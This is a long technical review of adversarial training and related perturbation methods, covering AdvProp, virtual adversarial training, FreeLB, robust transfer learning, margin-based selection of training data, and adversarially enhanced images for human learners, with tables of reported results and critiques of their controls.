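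In one test, networks were trained on adversarial examples for 175 epochs (passes through the data) and then on clean images for the remaining epochs. EfficientNet-B3's accuracy recovered to 81.5%. The larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, slightly more than the 84.5% it got from standard training. Clean training therefore reversed much of the accuracy loss, but it may also have erased useful features that the networks had learned from the adversarial examples.

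### One training step of AdvProp

Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, trains on both clean and adversarially perturbed images throughout, but normalises them separately. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts each activation's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose an activation has a mean of 0 on clean images and 4 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. If equal numbers of both are normalised together, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. A clean activation of 1, which is above average for clean images, then becomes (1 − 2)/2.24 = −0.45.

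AdvProp avoids this by giving each normalisation layer a second, auxiliary copy for perturbed images. One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on them against the current weights, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
3. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main normalisation layers.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, with their original labels, using the auxiliary layers.
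5. Add the two losses and update the weights. Both kinds of image share every layer except the normalisation layers.

AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers after training, so the finished network is no larger or slower than one trained without them. The table compares AdvProp with two other ways of training EfficientNet-B7. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, ImageNet-A contains photographs that are unusually difficult to classify, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces an image's textures while keeping its shapes.

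| Test set | Standard training | Clean and adversarial, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, error (lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

An even larger network trained with AdvProp reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. The gains on the altered test sets are now stronger evidence for the method than that record, because they are several times larger than the gain on ordinary photographs.

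Separate normalisation added only 0.1 points to EfficientNet-B7's ordinary accuracy but made more difference in four ResNets. Mixing clean and adversarial images with shared normalisation lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Later work cited in *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the learned scaling after normalisation, which AdvProp also duplicates, matters more than the separate means and standard deviations. This affects how the idea applies to vision transformers. They usually normalise each image separately, so clean and perturbed images don't share these statistics, but they still share the learned scaling.

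### The cost in computation

An attack with K steps needs K extra passes through the network for each image, and training on the resulting example needs one more. AdvProp therefore takes K + 2 times as much computation as standard training, or seven times as much with five attack steps. Mei and colleagues measured how much a ResNet-50 gains with different amounts of computation.

| Training | Relative cost | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
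|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 105 epochs | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5% |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| AdvProp, five attack steps, 15 epochs | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3% |
| AdvProp, one attack step, 35 epochs | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4% |

The third row is weaker evidence against training on adversarial examples than it seems, because a network that has seen each photograph only 15 times would probably do badly with any method. A fairer control would give standard training seven times the computation, to use for more epochs, stronger augmentation or a larger network.

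Fast AdvProp can be compared with standard training at equal compute. It attacks only a fraction of the images, uses a single attack step, and reuses the gradients from the attack to update the weights. It trains for fewer epochs to offset the remaining extra computation. Its advantage over standard training is 0.3 points on ImageNet and 2.1 on ImageNet-C. Adversarial examples thus seem to help slightly more than using the same compute for standard training, though much less than the original AdvProp results suggest.

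Augmentation methods that need less computation can produce similar gains. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation via Gradient-Guided and Sample-Aware Influence Estimation* (2025) uses gradients to guide augmentation and reports improvements of 0.5 to 1.1 points on ImageNet for three sizes of vision transformer, with little extra training time. These gains are about as large as AdvProp's on big networks, but no result here shows AdvProp giving a similar gain on transformers. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that an adversarially trained transformer makes fewer errors on clean and attacked images as its training set grows, but this doesn't establish whether standard training would have done better.

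### Consistency on unlabelled data

AdvProp needs labels, because its attack raises the loss for the correct class. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed, replaces the label with the model's own prediction and so works on unlabelled examples. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + δ) )

Here p(· | x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a two-class model gives an unlabelled photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat. If the worst perturbation lowers this to 60%, the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the probability falls only to 88%, the penalty is about 0.002. Training therefore pushes decision boundaries away from unlabelled examples, which helps if the classes form separate clusters. The attack has to start from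 a small random perturbation because the divergence has zero gradient at δ = 0.

The penalty can also entrench mistakes. If the model misclassifies a photograph of a dog, training makes the wrong answer more stable. Xie and colleagues also point out that this approach needs a great many unlabelled images.

Heinrich and colleagues use a related penalty on labelled recordings of birdsong. They train networks on clear recordings of single birds and test them on continuous recordings from fixed microphones, with wind, traffic and overlapping calls. The loss has one term for the label and one for the difference between the predictions on clean and perturbed sound. They compare five perturbation budgets on recordings from one site, then test the chosen budget on seven other datasets.

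Mean average precision, which measures how well the scores for each species rank the recordings, rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard type of convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a network that compares each recording with learned examples of each species. The second increase is the 10.5% relative gain reported in the paper's summary. The biggest improvement, from 0.25 to 0.32, came on a noisy dataset with many overlapping calls.

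Datasets that differed more from the training data tended to gain more. The rank correlation was 0.43 for attacks on the output and 0.75 for attacks on the internal representation, but with only seven datasets, neither correlation is significant at the 5% level. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training, and the baseline uses neither these perturbations nor the attack, so some of the gain could come from the weight perturbations alone.

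### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack can change the embedding slightly, which it can't do to the token itself. FreeLB (Zhu et al., 2020) runs several attack steps on the embeddings. Each step produces gradients for both the embeddings and the weights, and FreeLB averages the weight gradients into one update.

The trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance often looks different in language models. *RanAT4BIE* (2025) describes language tasks on which adversarial training improves both. One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning damages general features learned in pretraining and that adversarial training limits the damage. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that FreeLB, an adversarial training method, improves generalisation in most scenarios. *Unifying Adversarial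 Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes several kinds of adversarial training for models that score texts as "frequently win-win".

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, tested the idea on small datasets with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which updates only a small set of weights. They used a one-step attack that changed each number in the embeddings by 0.0001. On a small part of Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, training with the attack raised accuracy on clean inputs by 23.6 points with LoRA, a popular parameter-efficient method, but by only 1.3 points with full fine-tuning. The large gain from such a small perturbation may be due more to a poorly trained LoRA baseline than to the attack. With 1,000 examples from a dataset of word pairs, LoRA scored 89.8% with or without the attack.

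The embedding attack worked less well on text generation, so rewritten training examples replaced it. GPT-5.2 produces several paraphrases and misspelled versions of each training example, and the model trains on whichever version gives it the highest loss. The table shows scores on unaltered questions after LoRA fine-tuning on 200 examples. A 1-billion-parameter model answers questions about a passage in SQuAD, and a 7-billion-parameter model answers questions about tweets in TweetQA. SMART is an older adversarial method that also penalises inconsistent predictions.

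| Training | SQuAD, exact match | TweetQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.9 | 68.1 |
| Random noise on embeddings | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| Random text edits | 58.9 | 70.0 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 76.6 |
| SMART | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| Highest-loss rewrite | 59.8 | 80.8 |

FreeLB improved results on one task and worsened them on the other. Training on the rewrites gave the best results on both, but on SQuAD it beat random noise by only 0.1 points. The rewrites also add new text from a much stronger model, which could explain the gains. Training on a randomly chosen rewrite would test whether choosing the one with the highest loss matters.

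These experiments show that the approach can help pretrained language models when labelled data are scarce. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest current models would benefit.

### Scarce data in particle physics

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, built CONSERVAttack, an attack for data that people can't check by eye. Physicists train classifiers on simulated particle collisions and check the simulation against real data, mostly by comparing the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features. The attack is designed to keep both nearly unchanged over the whole dataset, but it may change individual events a lot.

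1. For each feature of an event, find the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
2. List several possible changes in that direction.
3. For each one, measure how far it would shift the feature's histogram and the table of correlations.
4. Make the change with the smallest weighted sum of the two shifts, or none if every candidate exceeds preset limits.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, leaving alone events that the classifier already gets wrong.

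One classifier separates Higgs boson events from background using 30 features per event. An adversarial attack changed its decision on 89% of events.

To test the attack as a way to augment scarce data, the team cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000. They trained a classifier, attacked its training events, and added the successful adversarial examples with their original labels, which at most doubled the training set. They then trained a new classifier from scratch. On clean test events, the AUC rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. The augmentation also improved results on a second task, identifying which particles produced a spray of debris, with the training set cut from about 280,000 events to 70,000.

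The benefit would probably have been smaller on the full datasets, since the team reduced them to leave room for improvement. The attack also needs a fairly large dataset to estimate histograms and correlations, so it suits medium-sized datasets. The larger training set also means up to twice as many weight updates per epoch. A comparison with random perturbations of the same size would show how much the attack itself contributed.

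An attack can preserve the overall statistics and still make individual labels wrong. If one event's feature moves from 1 to 9 and another's moves from 9 to 1, the histogram is unchanged, but both events are very different. The limit on correlations rules out only some of these exchanges. In a toy problem with two features, signal events form a cluster and background events form a ring around it. The attack moved many background events into the cluster, where nearly every clean event is signal. Adding those events to the training data as background would wrongly teach the classifier to associate the cluster with background.

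### Transfer from robust models

Adversarial training can also help indirectly, by producing a better starting point for another task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and standard ImageNet networks as starting points for 12 other image datasets. They tried both training only a linear classifier on the frozen network's last-layer features and fine-tuning the whole network.

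With fixed features, the best robust network beat the best standard one on all 12 datasets, by an average of 5.2 points. Much of this gain came from CIFAR-10 (95.5% compared with 81.3%) and CIFAR-100 (81.2% compared with 60.1%). Without those two, the average gain was 2.7 points. With full fine-tuning, the average gain over all 12 datasets was 0.8 points, and the difference was not significant on four of them. Robust features thus matter most when training on the new task can't change them much.

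Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy on the source dataset and robustness each improve transfer, although adversarial training increases robustness but reduces accuracy. One architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet after standard training and 56.8% after robust training with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the standard version scored 96.1% and the robust version 97.3%. Among six robust networks trained with the same budget, those more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR-10.

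The best budget depended on the target dataset. They compared many budgets using one set of random seeds, then measured the best one again with new seeds. This guards against choosing a lucky run, but a separate validation set is needed to avoid choosing a budget that happens to suit the test images.

The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on the size of the details that distinguish the classes. If the label depends on a single pixel that is either 0 or δ, a network trained to ignore changes larger than δ can't tell the classes apart. CIFAR photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, so they contain only coarse detail when enlarged for an ImageNet network. When the team shrank the images in every other dataset to that size and enlarged them again, larger budgets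 worked best there too. The large gains on CIFAR may therefore come partly from the standard network's reliance on fine detail that enlarged images lack.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar overall result with six target datasets, and found the largest gains when few target images were available. Training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 worked better than with either of two ℓ∞ budgets. This may explain why an ℓ∞-trained network in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) transferred less accurately to CIFAR than a standard one. But Utrera and colleagues got better results on CIFAR with the smaller of their ℓ∞ budgets, whereas Salman and colleagues found that larger ℓ2 budgets worked better for CIFAR than for other datasets. An analyst should therefore tune the budget for each target.

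Utrera and colleagues also found that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which could help them transfer. That can't be the full explanation, since Salman and colleagues found that networks trained on images with altered textures transferred less well than robust ones on every dataset compared.

All of these results come from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It is not known whether the advantage holds for current models, which learn from far more images and may already have the features that robust training supplied. A fair test would also give the standard model the extra computation that robust pretraining uses.

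### Choosing the settings

The best perturbation budget rises with network capacity. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network that Xie and colleagues tested, scored 77.6% with one attack step and a budget of 1 intensity level, but 77.1% with five steps and a budget of 4. Standard training gave about 77.3%, so the stronger attack made the network worse. EfficientNet-B7 improved from 85.0% to 85.2% with the stronger attack. Xie and colleagues chose the attack strength on the same images they used to report results, which inflates the small network's score most.

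More attack steps don't always improve clean accuracy. In Mei and colleagues' tests, one step gave the best score on ordinary photographs and five steps gave the best on corrupted ones, so the best number of steps depends on the data the model will be used on. Attacking 20% of the images, instead of pairing every image with an adversarial copy, reduced the gain on ImageNet from 1.3 points to 0.4, but it also reduced the computation from three times that of standard training to 1.2 times.

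Several signs suggest that the added examples are doing harm:

- Accuracy on clean validation data falls as the budget or the share of adversarial examples rises. The attack may be too strong for the network, or the perturbations may remove features it needs.
- People, or a trusted simulation, give the perturbed examples a different label, as can happen in the two-number example. The budget is then too large for at least some examples.
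- The network is more accurate on perturbed training examples than on clean ones. The perturbation may be giving away the label that the attack used to compute it. Mei and colleagues met a form of this leak when images in the same batch shared normalisation statistics, and fixed it by shuffling the images between batches.

### The control for augmentation and compute

An improvement over standard training could come from the extra examples, the extra computation or the adversarial direction of the perturbations. To isolate the effect of the direction, an analyst can train a second network with random perturbations instead of adversarial ones, keeping the number of added examples, the ordinary augmentation and the total computation the same. Since random perturbations don't require running an attack, the second network should train for longer to match the computation.

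Random perturbations need their own size limit. In d dimensions, a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/√d as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, or about 1/28 as much for a single 768-dimensional word embedding. Random noise of equal size may therefore perform worse only because it is too weak. The analyst should tune both limits on validation data with the same number of trials, then compare the two networks over several random seeds, on ordinary test data and on the kind of shifted data the model will face.

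## Selecting, checking and editing data

An adversarial attack produces perturbed copies of examples to train on. The size of the smallest change it finds that flips an example's predicted label also estimates that example's margin, which can help analysts decide which examples to label, keep or check. Analysts can also use the attack's gradients to edit an example so that it is easier to recognise.

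### Ranking examples by margin

The earlier classifier, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, has a weight vector of length 5. Three examples labelled positive, (3, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), score 8, 1 and −6. Dividing by 5 gives signed distances of 1.6, 0.2 and −1.2, where a minus sign means that the classifier disagrees with the label.

Active learning, which selects unlabelled examples for people to label, would pick one like (2, 0), because the classifier's decision there is the easiest to flip. Label checking would flag (1, −1), because it lies well inside the wrong class. Pruning, which shrinks a training set, might drop (3, 1), because a classifier trained without it would probably still classify it correctly.

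The usual two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), ranks the three examples in the same order without an attack, with values of 0.0003, 0.31 and 6.0. Loss and signed distance always give the same order in a linear classifier, but they can differ in a neural network because the score is steeper in some places than in others. An example with a score of 8 may be only 0.2 from the boundary if its score falls by 40 per unit of distance, while one with a score of 1 may be 2 away if its score falls by 0.5 per unit. An attack is therefore worth running only if steepness matters for the task, and it should do better than loss and confidence, which are the baselines.

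For a deep network, an attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, because the decision boundary may be closer than the point the attack finds. If two examples have true margins of 0.3 and 0.5, and the attack changes their predicted labels at distances 0.9 and 0.5, it ranks them in the wrong order. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) notes that stronger attacks than DeepFool estimate the margin more precisely but need more computation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) measured margins accurately with constrained optimisation, but switched to a modified DeepFool for a benchmark of 550 models because the accurate method was too slow. On a small network, a verifier can settle a doubtful comparison if its lower bound for one example exceeds the attack's upper bound for the other.

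### Choosing which examples to label

*Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) used DeepFool to choose which images people should label. Each round has five steps.

1. Train the network on the images labelled so far.
2. Draw a random pool of unlabelled images.
3. Run DeepFool on each one and record the ℓ2 size of the perturbation.
4. Ask a person to label the images with the smallest perturbations.
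5. Add those images to the training set, along with their adversarial versions under the same labels.

They compared this with random selection, choosing the images whose predicted probabilities have the highest entropy (those the network is least sure about), and core-set selection, which looks for a group of images that lies close to all the others in the network's last layer. The table gives test accuracy after 1,000 labels. Shoe-Bag contains photographs of shoes and handbags, and Quick-Draw contains doodles in four classes.

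| Dataset and network | DeepFool | Core-set | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 98.6% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Shoe-Bag, VGG8 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 83.8% | 97.1% |
| Quick-Draw, LeNet5 | 91.1% | 90.5% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |

DeepFool beat entropy and random choice in every row, though with only 100 labels it was slightly worse than random choice on Shoe-Bag with LeNet5 (94.6% compared with 95.5%). The 83.8% accuracy for entropy is unreliable. It was the same with 100, 500, 800 and 1,000 labels, so some of those runs probably failed to train.

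DeepFool needed fewer labels than core-set selection on MNIST but more on Shoe-Bag. To come close to the accuracy of the full MNIST training set, LeNet5 needed 1,210 labels with DeepFool and 1,810 with core-set selection. On Shoe-Bag, it needed 1,070 with DeepFool and 860 with core-set selection. DeepFool took 127 seconds to choose ten images from a pool of 800, while core-set selection took at least 785. Selecting by entropy takes far less computation than either, because it needs only one pass through the network per image.

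Only the DeepFool method trains on adversarial copies, which confounds the comparison. Its 1,210 labels produced 2,410 training images, and some of its advantage may come from this augmentation rather than from the choice of images. Adding adversarial copies of the randomly chosen images would separate the two effects. The method also scores each image separately, so it may select several near-duplicates at once. Ducoffe and Precioso suggest adding a rule that favours variety.

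They also say that the copies cannot corrupt the training set, since an image and its adversarial version share a label by definition. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) disputes this. If six in ten people read a smudged digit as a 4, but only five in ten do after the perturbation, copying the label "4" adds noise. DeepFool's perturbations are small, so the noise should be slight for most images. However, the method picks examples near a boundary, and some of those will also be ambiguous to people.

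### Choosing which examples to keep

Pruning with DeepFool applies the same ranking to data that already have labels. According to *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), the method keeps the examples that need the smallest perturbations to change the model's prediction, assuming that they carry the most information about the decision boundary.

DeepFool gave mediocre results in *SubZeroCore* (Moser, Nauen and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods for selecting training images from CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on all the images scores 95.6%. Trained on only the 20% that DeepFool selected, it scored 82.7%. The same number of images scored 86.6% when chosen because the network repeatedly learned and then forgot them during training, and 87.3% when chosen by a greedy version of core-set selection, which needed no trained network. DeepFool did beat several gradient-based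 methods, which scored between 71% and 78%. Moser and colleagues left DeepFool out of their ImageNet comparison because it needed too much memory and time.

Random selection can also be hard to beat. *Exploring Data Redundancy in Real-world Image Classification through Data Selection* (2023) compared subsets containing 30% of the data, chosen by DeepFool, by low confidence and in other ways. On one dataset, Indoor, a uniformly random subset gave the best results. The paper's suggested explanation is that the dataset has few images per class and the selected subsets were biased.

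In an extreme case of that bias, an analyst keeps only the 1% of cat photographs nearest the boundary, so the new network is trained on half-hidden and unusual cats and may get no typical ones. Examples with large margins are redundant only while enough similar ones remain. Moser and colleagues accordingly recommend favouring densely populated regions when pruning heavily and wide coverage when pruning lightly.

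### Looking for wrong labels

For label checking, the side of the decision boundary an example lies on matters as well as its distance from the boundary. One approach is to record how far each example lies on the wrong side. Another is to count the PGD steps an attack needs to move the model's prediction away from the example's given label. *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this count to study data with wrong labels. The count is coarser than a distance, but adversarial training produces it without extra computation.

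A large network can memorise a wrong label and place the example well inside the region for that label, which hides the error. Each example should therefore be scored with a model that did not train on it. For instance, the data can be split into five parts and each part scored with a model trained on the other four. Stopping training before the network memorises the errors also works. *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) found that mislabelled examples have clearly larger losses than correct ones while the learning rate is high, and that the network starts to fit them only as the rate falls. The paper's method removes examples with suspiciously high losses and needs no adversarial attack.

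None of these studies compares attack distance with loss on the same set of wrong labels, so they provide no evidence that attack distance finds more of them. A simple test would be to change 5% of the labels at random, rank the data by each score, and count how many changed labels appear in the top 5% of each list.

Evidence from pruning is indirect and not encouraging. When Moser and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, DeepFool was not among the three selection methods that held up best. Those were their own method, the one based on forgetting, and one that looks for neighbouring examples with contrasting predictions. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) rejected DeepFool and two other criteria for cleaning deliberately poisoned data, and relies on loss and uncertainty instead. It reports that subsets chosen by the rejected criteria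 were unstable, failed to exclude poisoned images or lowered ordinary accuracy.

Whichever score is used, a rare example can look like a mislabelled one. The signed distance of −1.2 at (1, −1) could mean that someone entered the wrong label, or that the example is a correctly labelled positive of a kind the classifier has hardly seen, such as a penguin among photographs of birds. In the second case, deleting it would leave the classifier with even fewer examples of that kind. Moser and colleagues' method gives less weight to isolated examples because wrong labels often lie among them, so it will also tend to discard rare examples that are correctly labelled. A person should look at flagged examples before anyone removes them, and if one subgroup is flagged far more often than the rest, the model may need more data from it.

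The scores also depend on the model. An example at (4, −3) labelled positive has a signed distance of −1 under the classifier above, but +0.4 under 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5, so only one of the two would flag it. In Ducoffe and Precioso's tests, images chosen for one network usually helped another, but there were exceptions. LeNet5 reached 91.1% on Quick-Draw with 1,000 images chosen for it, but only 89.2% with images chosen for VGG8, slightly less than the 89.4% it reached with random ones. An analyst who plans to reuse a dataset can score it with several architectures and trust the examples they agree on.

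### Choosing which examples to attack

The most recent work on margin scores aims instead to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by attacking only part of each batch. All the examples stay in the training set with their labels. The results show which examples are useful to perturb, and do not directly apply to labelling or pruning.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of each batch, favouring examples with a small logit margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest rival score. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was 40.3% accurate under PGD, compared with 30.2% when they chose the quarter at random and 38.0% when they attacked every image. Training time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, although they describe this as nearly a twofold reduction.

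*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, October 2026) retested the margin rule on a slightly different network and did not reproduce its advantage over random choice. With 20% of each batch attacked, the margin rule and random choice both scored 31.9% or 32.0% on CIFAR-10. The margin rule scored higher on CIFAR-100 (12.8% compared with 10.2%) and lower on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes (5.9% compared with 8.8%). It also took longer than attacking every image: about five times as long on CIFAR-10, nearly three times on CIFAR-100 and almost twice on Tiny-ImageNet. Since computing a logit margin needs only one pass through the network, the slowness probably comes from the implementation, which leaves some doubt about how closely the retest matched the original.

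Asante and colleagues argue that a margin measured at one point does not show how quickly the scores change nearby. They prove that a classifier can have any margin and any steepness at the same input. In their construction, the gap between the two class scores is A at the input and shrinks by n for each unit moved in one direction. With A = 8 and n = 80, the logit margin looks large, but the boundary is only 0.1 away. This objection to the logit margin is sound, but it does not apply to the distance that an attack estimates, A/n, which already takes steepness into account.

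Their alternative makes an altered copy T(x) of each image by flipping, shifting or partly erasing it, and computes

‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖ / ‖x − T(x)‖

where f gives all the class scores. It then attacks the 20% or 30% of images with the highest ratios. At 20%, the network's accuracy under attack was 38.5% on CIFAR-10, higher than the 36.1% from attacking every image, and 12.9% compared with 8.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Asante and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds the classifier's greatest steepness nearby, but only if the altered copy is itself nearby, and a flipped photograph usually isn't. The evaluation also relies on PGD alone, so a stronger attack might narrow the lead.

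The time saved also varies. On CIFAR-10, training took 16.1 minutes instead of 18.7, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took half as long as full adversarial training. The reported 56% saving on CIFAR-100 is doubtful, because full adversarial training took twice as long there as on CIFAR-10, even though both datasets have the same number of images of the same size.

### Covering the evidence a model relies on

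An analyst can also edit training examples instead of selecting them. A network that recognises swans only by their heads will fail when the head is hidden, although a person could still recognise the bird by its neck and wings. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) proposes using attributions to find the part of an image that a network relies on, weakening that part, and training on the edited images.

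1. Pick a rival class at random from those the network ranks highest after the correct one.
2. Divide the image into regions. Add regions to a mask one at a time, choosing those whose removal most favours the rival and which, shown alone, still support the correct class.
3. Fill the masked regions with a mixture of a coarse version of the image, a blurred version and its average colour.
4. Keep the edited image only if the correct class's lead has shrunk but the network still predicts that class.
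5. Train on the original and edited images, both with the original label.

This method resembles adversarial training with a different set of allowed changes, because it searches for the regions whose removal most reduces the network's performance. Training with it took 1.54 times as long as ordinary training.

The largest gains came from a linear classifier trained on top of the image network CLIP, with CLIP's own weights held fixed. Its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet, and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. Networks in which all weights were trained gained less. A vision transformer improved from 79.0% to 81.5% on ImageNet and from 37.1% to 40.8% on ImageNet-R, while a ResNet-101 improved by 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and not at all on ImageNet.

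The attribution accounts for only a small part of the CLIP result. Without the mixed filling, counterfactual region selection raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.1 points, and the filling added another 14.9. Blurring random regions in the same way would be the obvious control, and might achieve much of this gain. Poor attributions can also lower accuracy. When Chen and colleagues chose the regions with a counterfactual version of Grad-CAM, accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet fell slightly below that of ordinary training. The attributions from their own method became scattered on some low-resolution images.

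### Objects designed to be recognised

A company that runs delivery drones controls its landing pads as well as its vision software, so it can design the pads to suit the software. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, do this by reversing the sign of an attack:

minimise L(x + δ, y) over the allowed changes δ

For the linear classifier, a step of length 0.4 along the weights moves (2, 0) to (2.24, 0.32) and raises the score from 1 to 3. A designer cannot adjust every pixel a camera records, so the method keeps the classifier fixed and optimises a printed patch or the surface of an object. To make a patch, it pastes the current version onto training photographs of the class at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusts the patch to lower the classifier's loss. To design a surface, it renders a 3D model of the object against random backgrounds.

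Patches covering 5% of the image raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs by 31.7 points on average, though neither the patches nor the network had been trained on those corruptions. In a simulator, a drone landed faster and more reliably on an optimised landing pad, including in bad weather. The team also printed patches, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object in various positions. A ResNet-18 recognised a toy racing car in 83% of the photographs with the patch and 22% without. The gains were smaller for an eggnog carton (44% and 22%), a coffee pot (56% and 39%) and a model plane (83% and 67%). The percentages are consistent with about 18 photographs per object, which would make the coffee pot's gain three photographs.

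These gains do not mean that the network has become better at recognising cars, because each patch is made for one class and so works partly as a label. That is fine for a landing pad, whose owner decides what carries the pattern. But the same patch on the wrong object would probably cause an error, as an adversarial patch does, and a copy could lead the drone to the wrong place. The pattern may also stop working when the company replaces its network, so it is worth testing on several networks before painting the pad.

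### Enhanced images for human learners

Image changes computed on robust models can alter what people report seeing, so they might also help people learn. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust ResNet-50's score for the correct class to estimate how easy an image is for people. They also enhanced images by changing them, within an ℓ2 budget, to raise that score.

They first tested both uses on images of familiar animals, shown for 17 milliseconds. The model's score was better than earlier measures of difficulty at predicting whether a person would answer correctly (AUC 0.72). Enhancement with a budget of 20 raised people's accuracy from 75% to 84%, while three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect.

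The main trial taught novices to identify four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue. The researchers recruited 521 people online across all their experiments and assigned them at random, usually about 30 to a group. Each learner saw 128 training images, with feedback after every answer, and then took a test of 40 new images without feedback. In every group, the test images were randomly chosen and unaltered.

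The full method started with images from the easiest tenth of each class, enhanced with a budget of 8. Over the first six of eight training blocks, the researchers added harder images and halved the budget after each block. The last two blocks were the same as the control group's. To see which part mattered, the researchers also tested enhancement and easy images separately, both in this order and shuffled. The table gives average test accuracy and training time; guessing would give 25% accuracy.

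| Training images | Moths | Time | Skin lesions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 47% | 14.0 min | 38% | 13.5 min |
| Enhanced, with a falling budget | 58% | 11.8 min | 45% | 13.1 min |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 15.1 min | 39% | 13.3 min |
| Easy images first | 49% | 13.9 min | 44% | 11.5 min |
| Easier images, in shuffled order | 58% | 12.6 min | 45% | 11.0 min |
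| Full method | 60% | 11.1 min | 47% | 10.5 min |

The full method improved accuracy significantly in all three tasks. Talbot and colleagues report gains of 33% to 72% relative to the control group's lead over guessing. For moths, the lead over guessing was about 22 percentage points in the control group and 35 with the full method.

People taught with the full method were not significantly more accurate than those taught with enhancement alone or with easier images in shuffled order, so a teacher could get most of the benefit without altering any image. Moving gradually from easy to hard images helped when combined with enhancement but not with selection. No group in the table learned from images chosen or enhanced by a standard model, so the trial does not show how much robust training contributed. Participants were tested straight after their training, so it is unknown whether the advantage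 lasts for weeks. It is also unknown whether the method helps medical students who already know what to look for.

### When edits repeat the model's errors

Edited images can mislead if the model has learned a narrow or biased version of a class. Strong enhancement made benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which brings out a real difference from melanoma but hides how varied benign moles are. Talbot and colleagues also warn that their skin images come mostly from people with pale skin, so the model may make every melanoma look more like melanoma on pale skin, and learners could pick up that bias. Their test would not detect the bias because the test images come from the same dataset.

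Counterfactual augmentation can fail in a similar way. Suppose a classifier recognises ducks mainly by the water and slightly by the bird. If the search masks the bird, the classifier's lead for "duck" shrinks, but the water keeps the prediction the same. The image passes both checks in step 4, because the check that it still shows a duck relies on the same classifier's prediction. It then enters the training set as a duck, although no duck is visible, and the next round of training strengthens the link between ducks and water.

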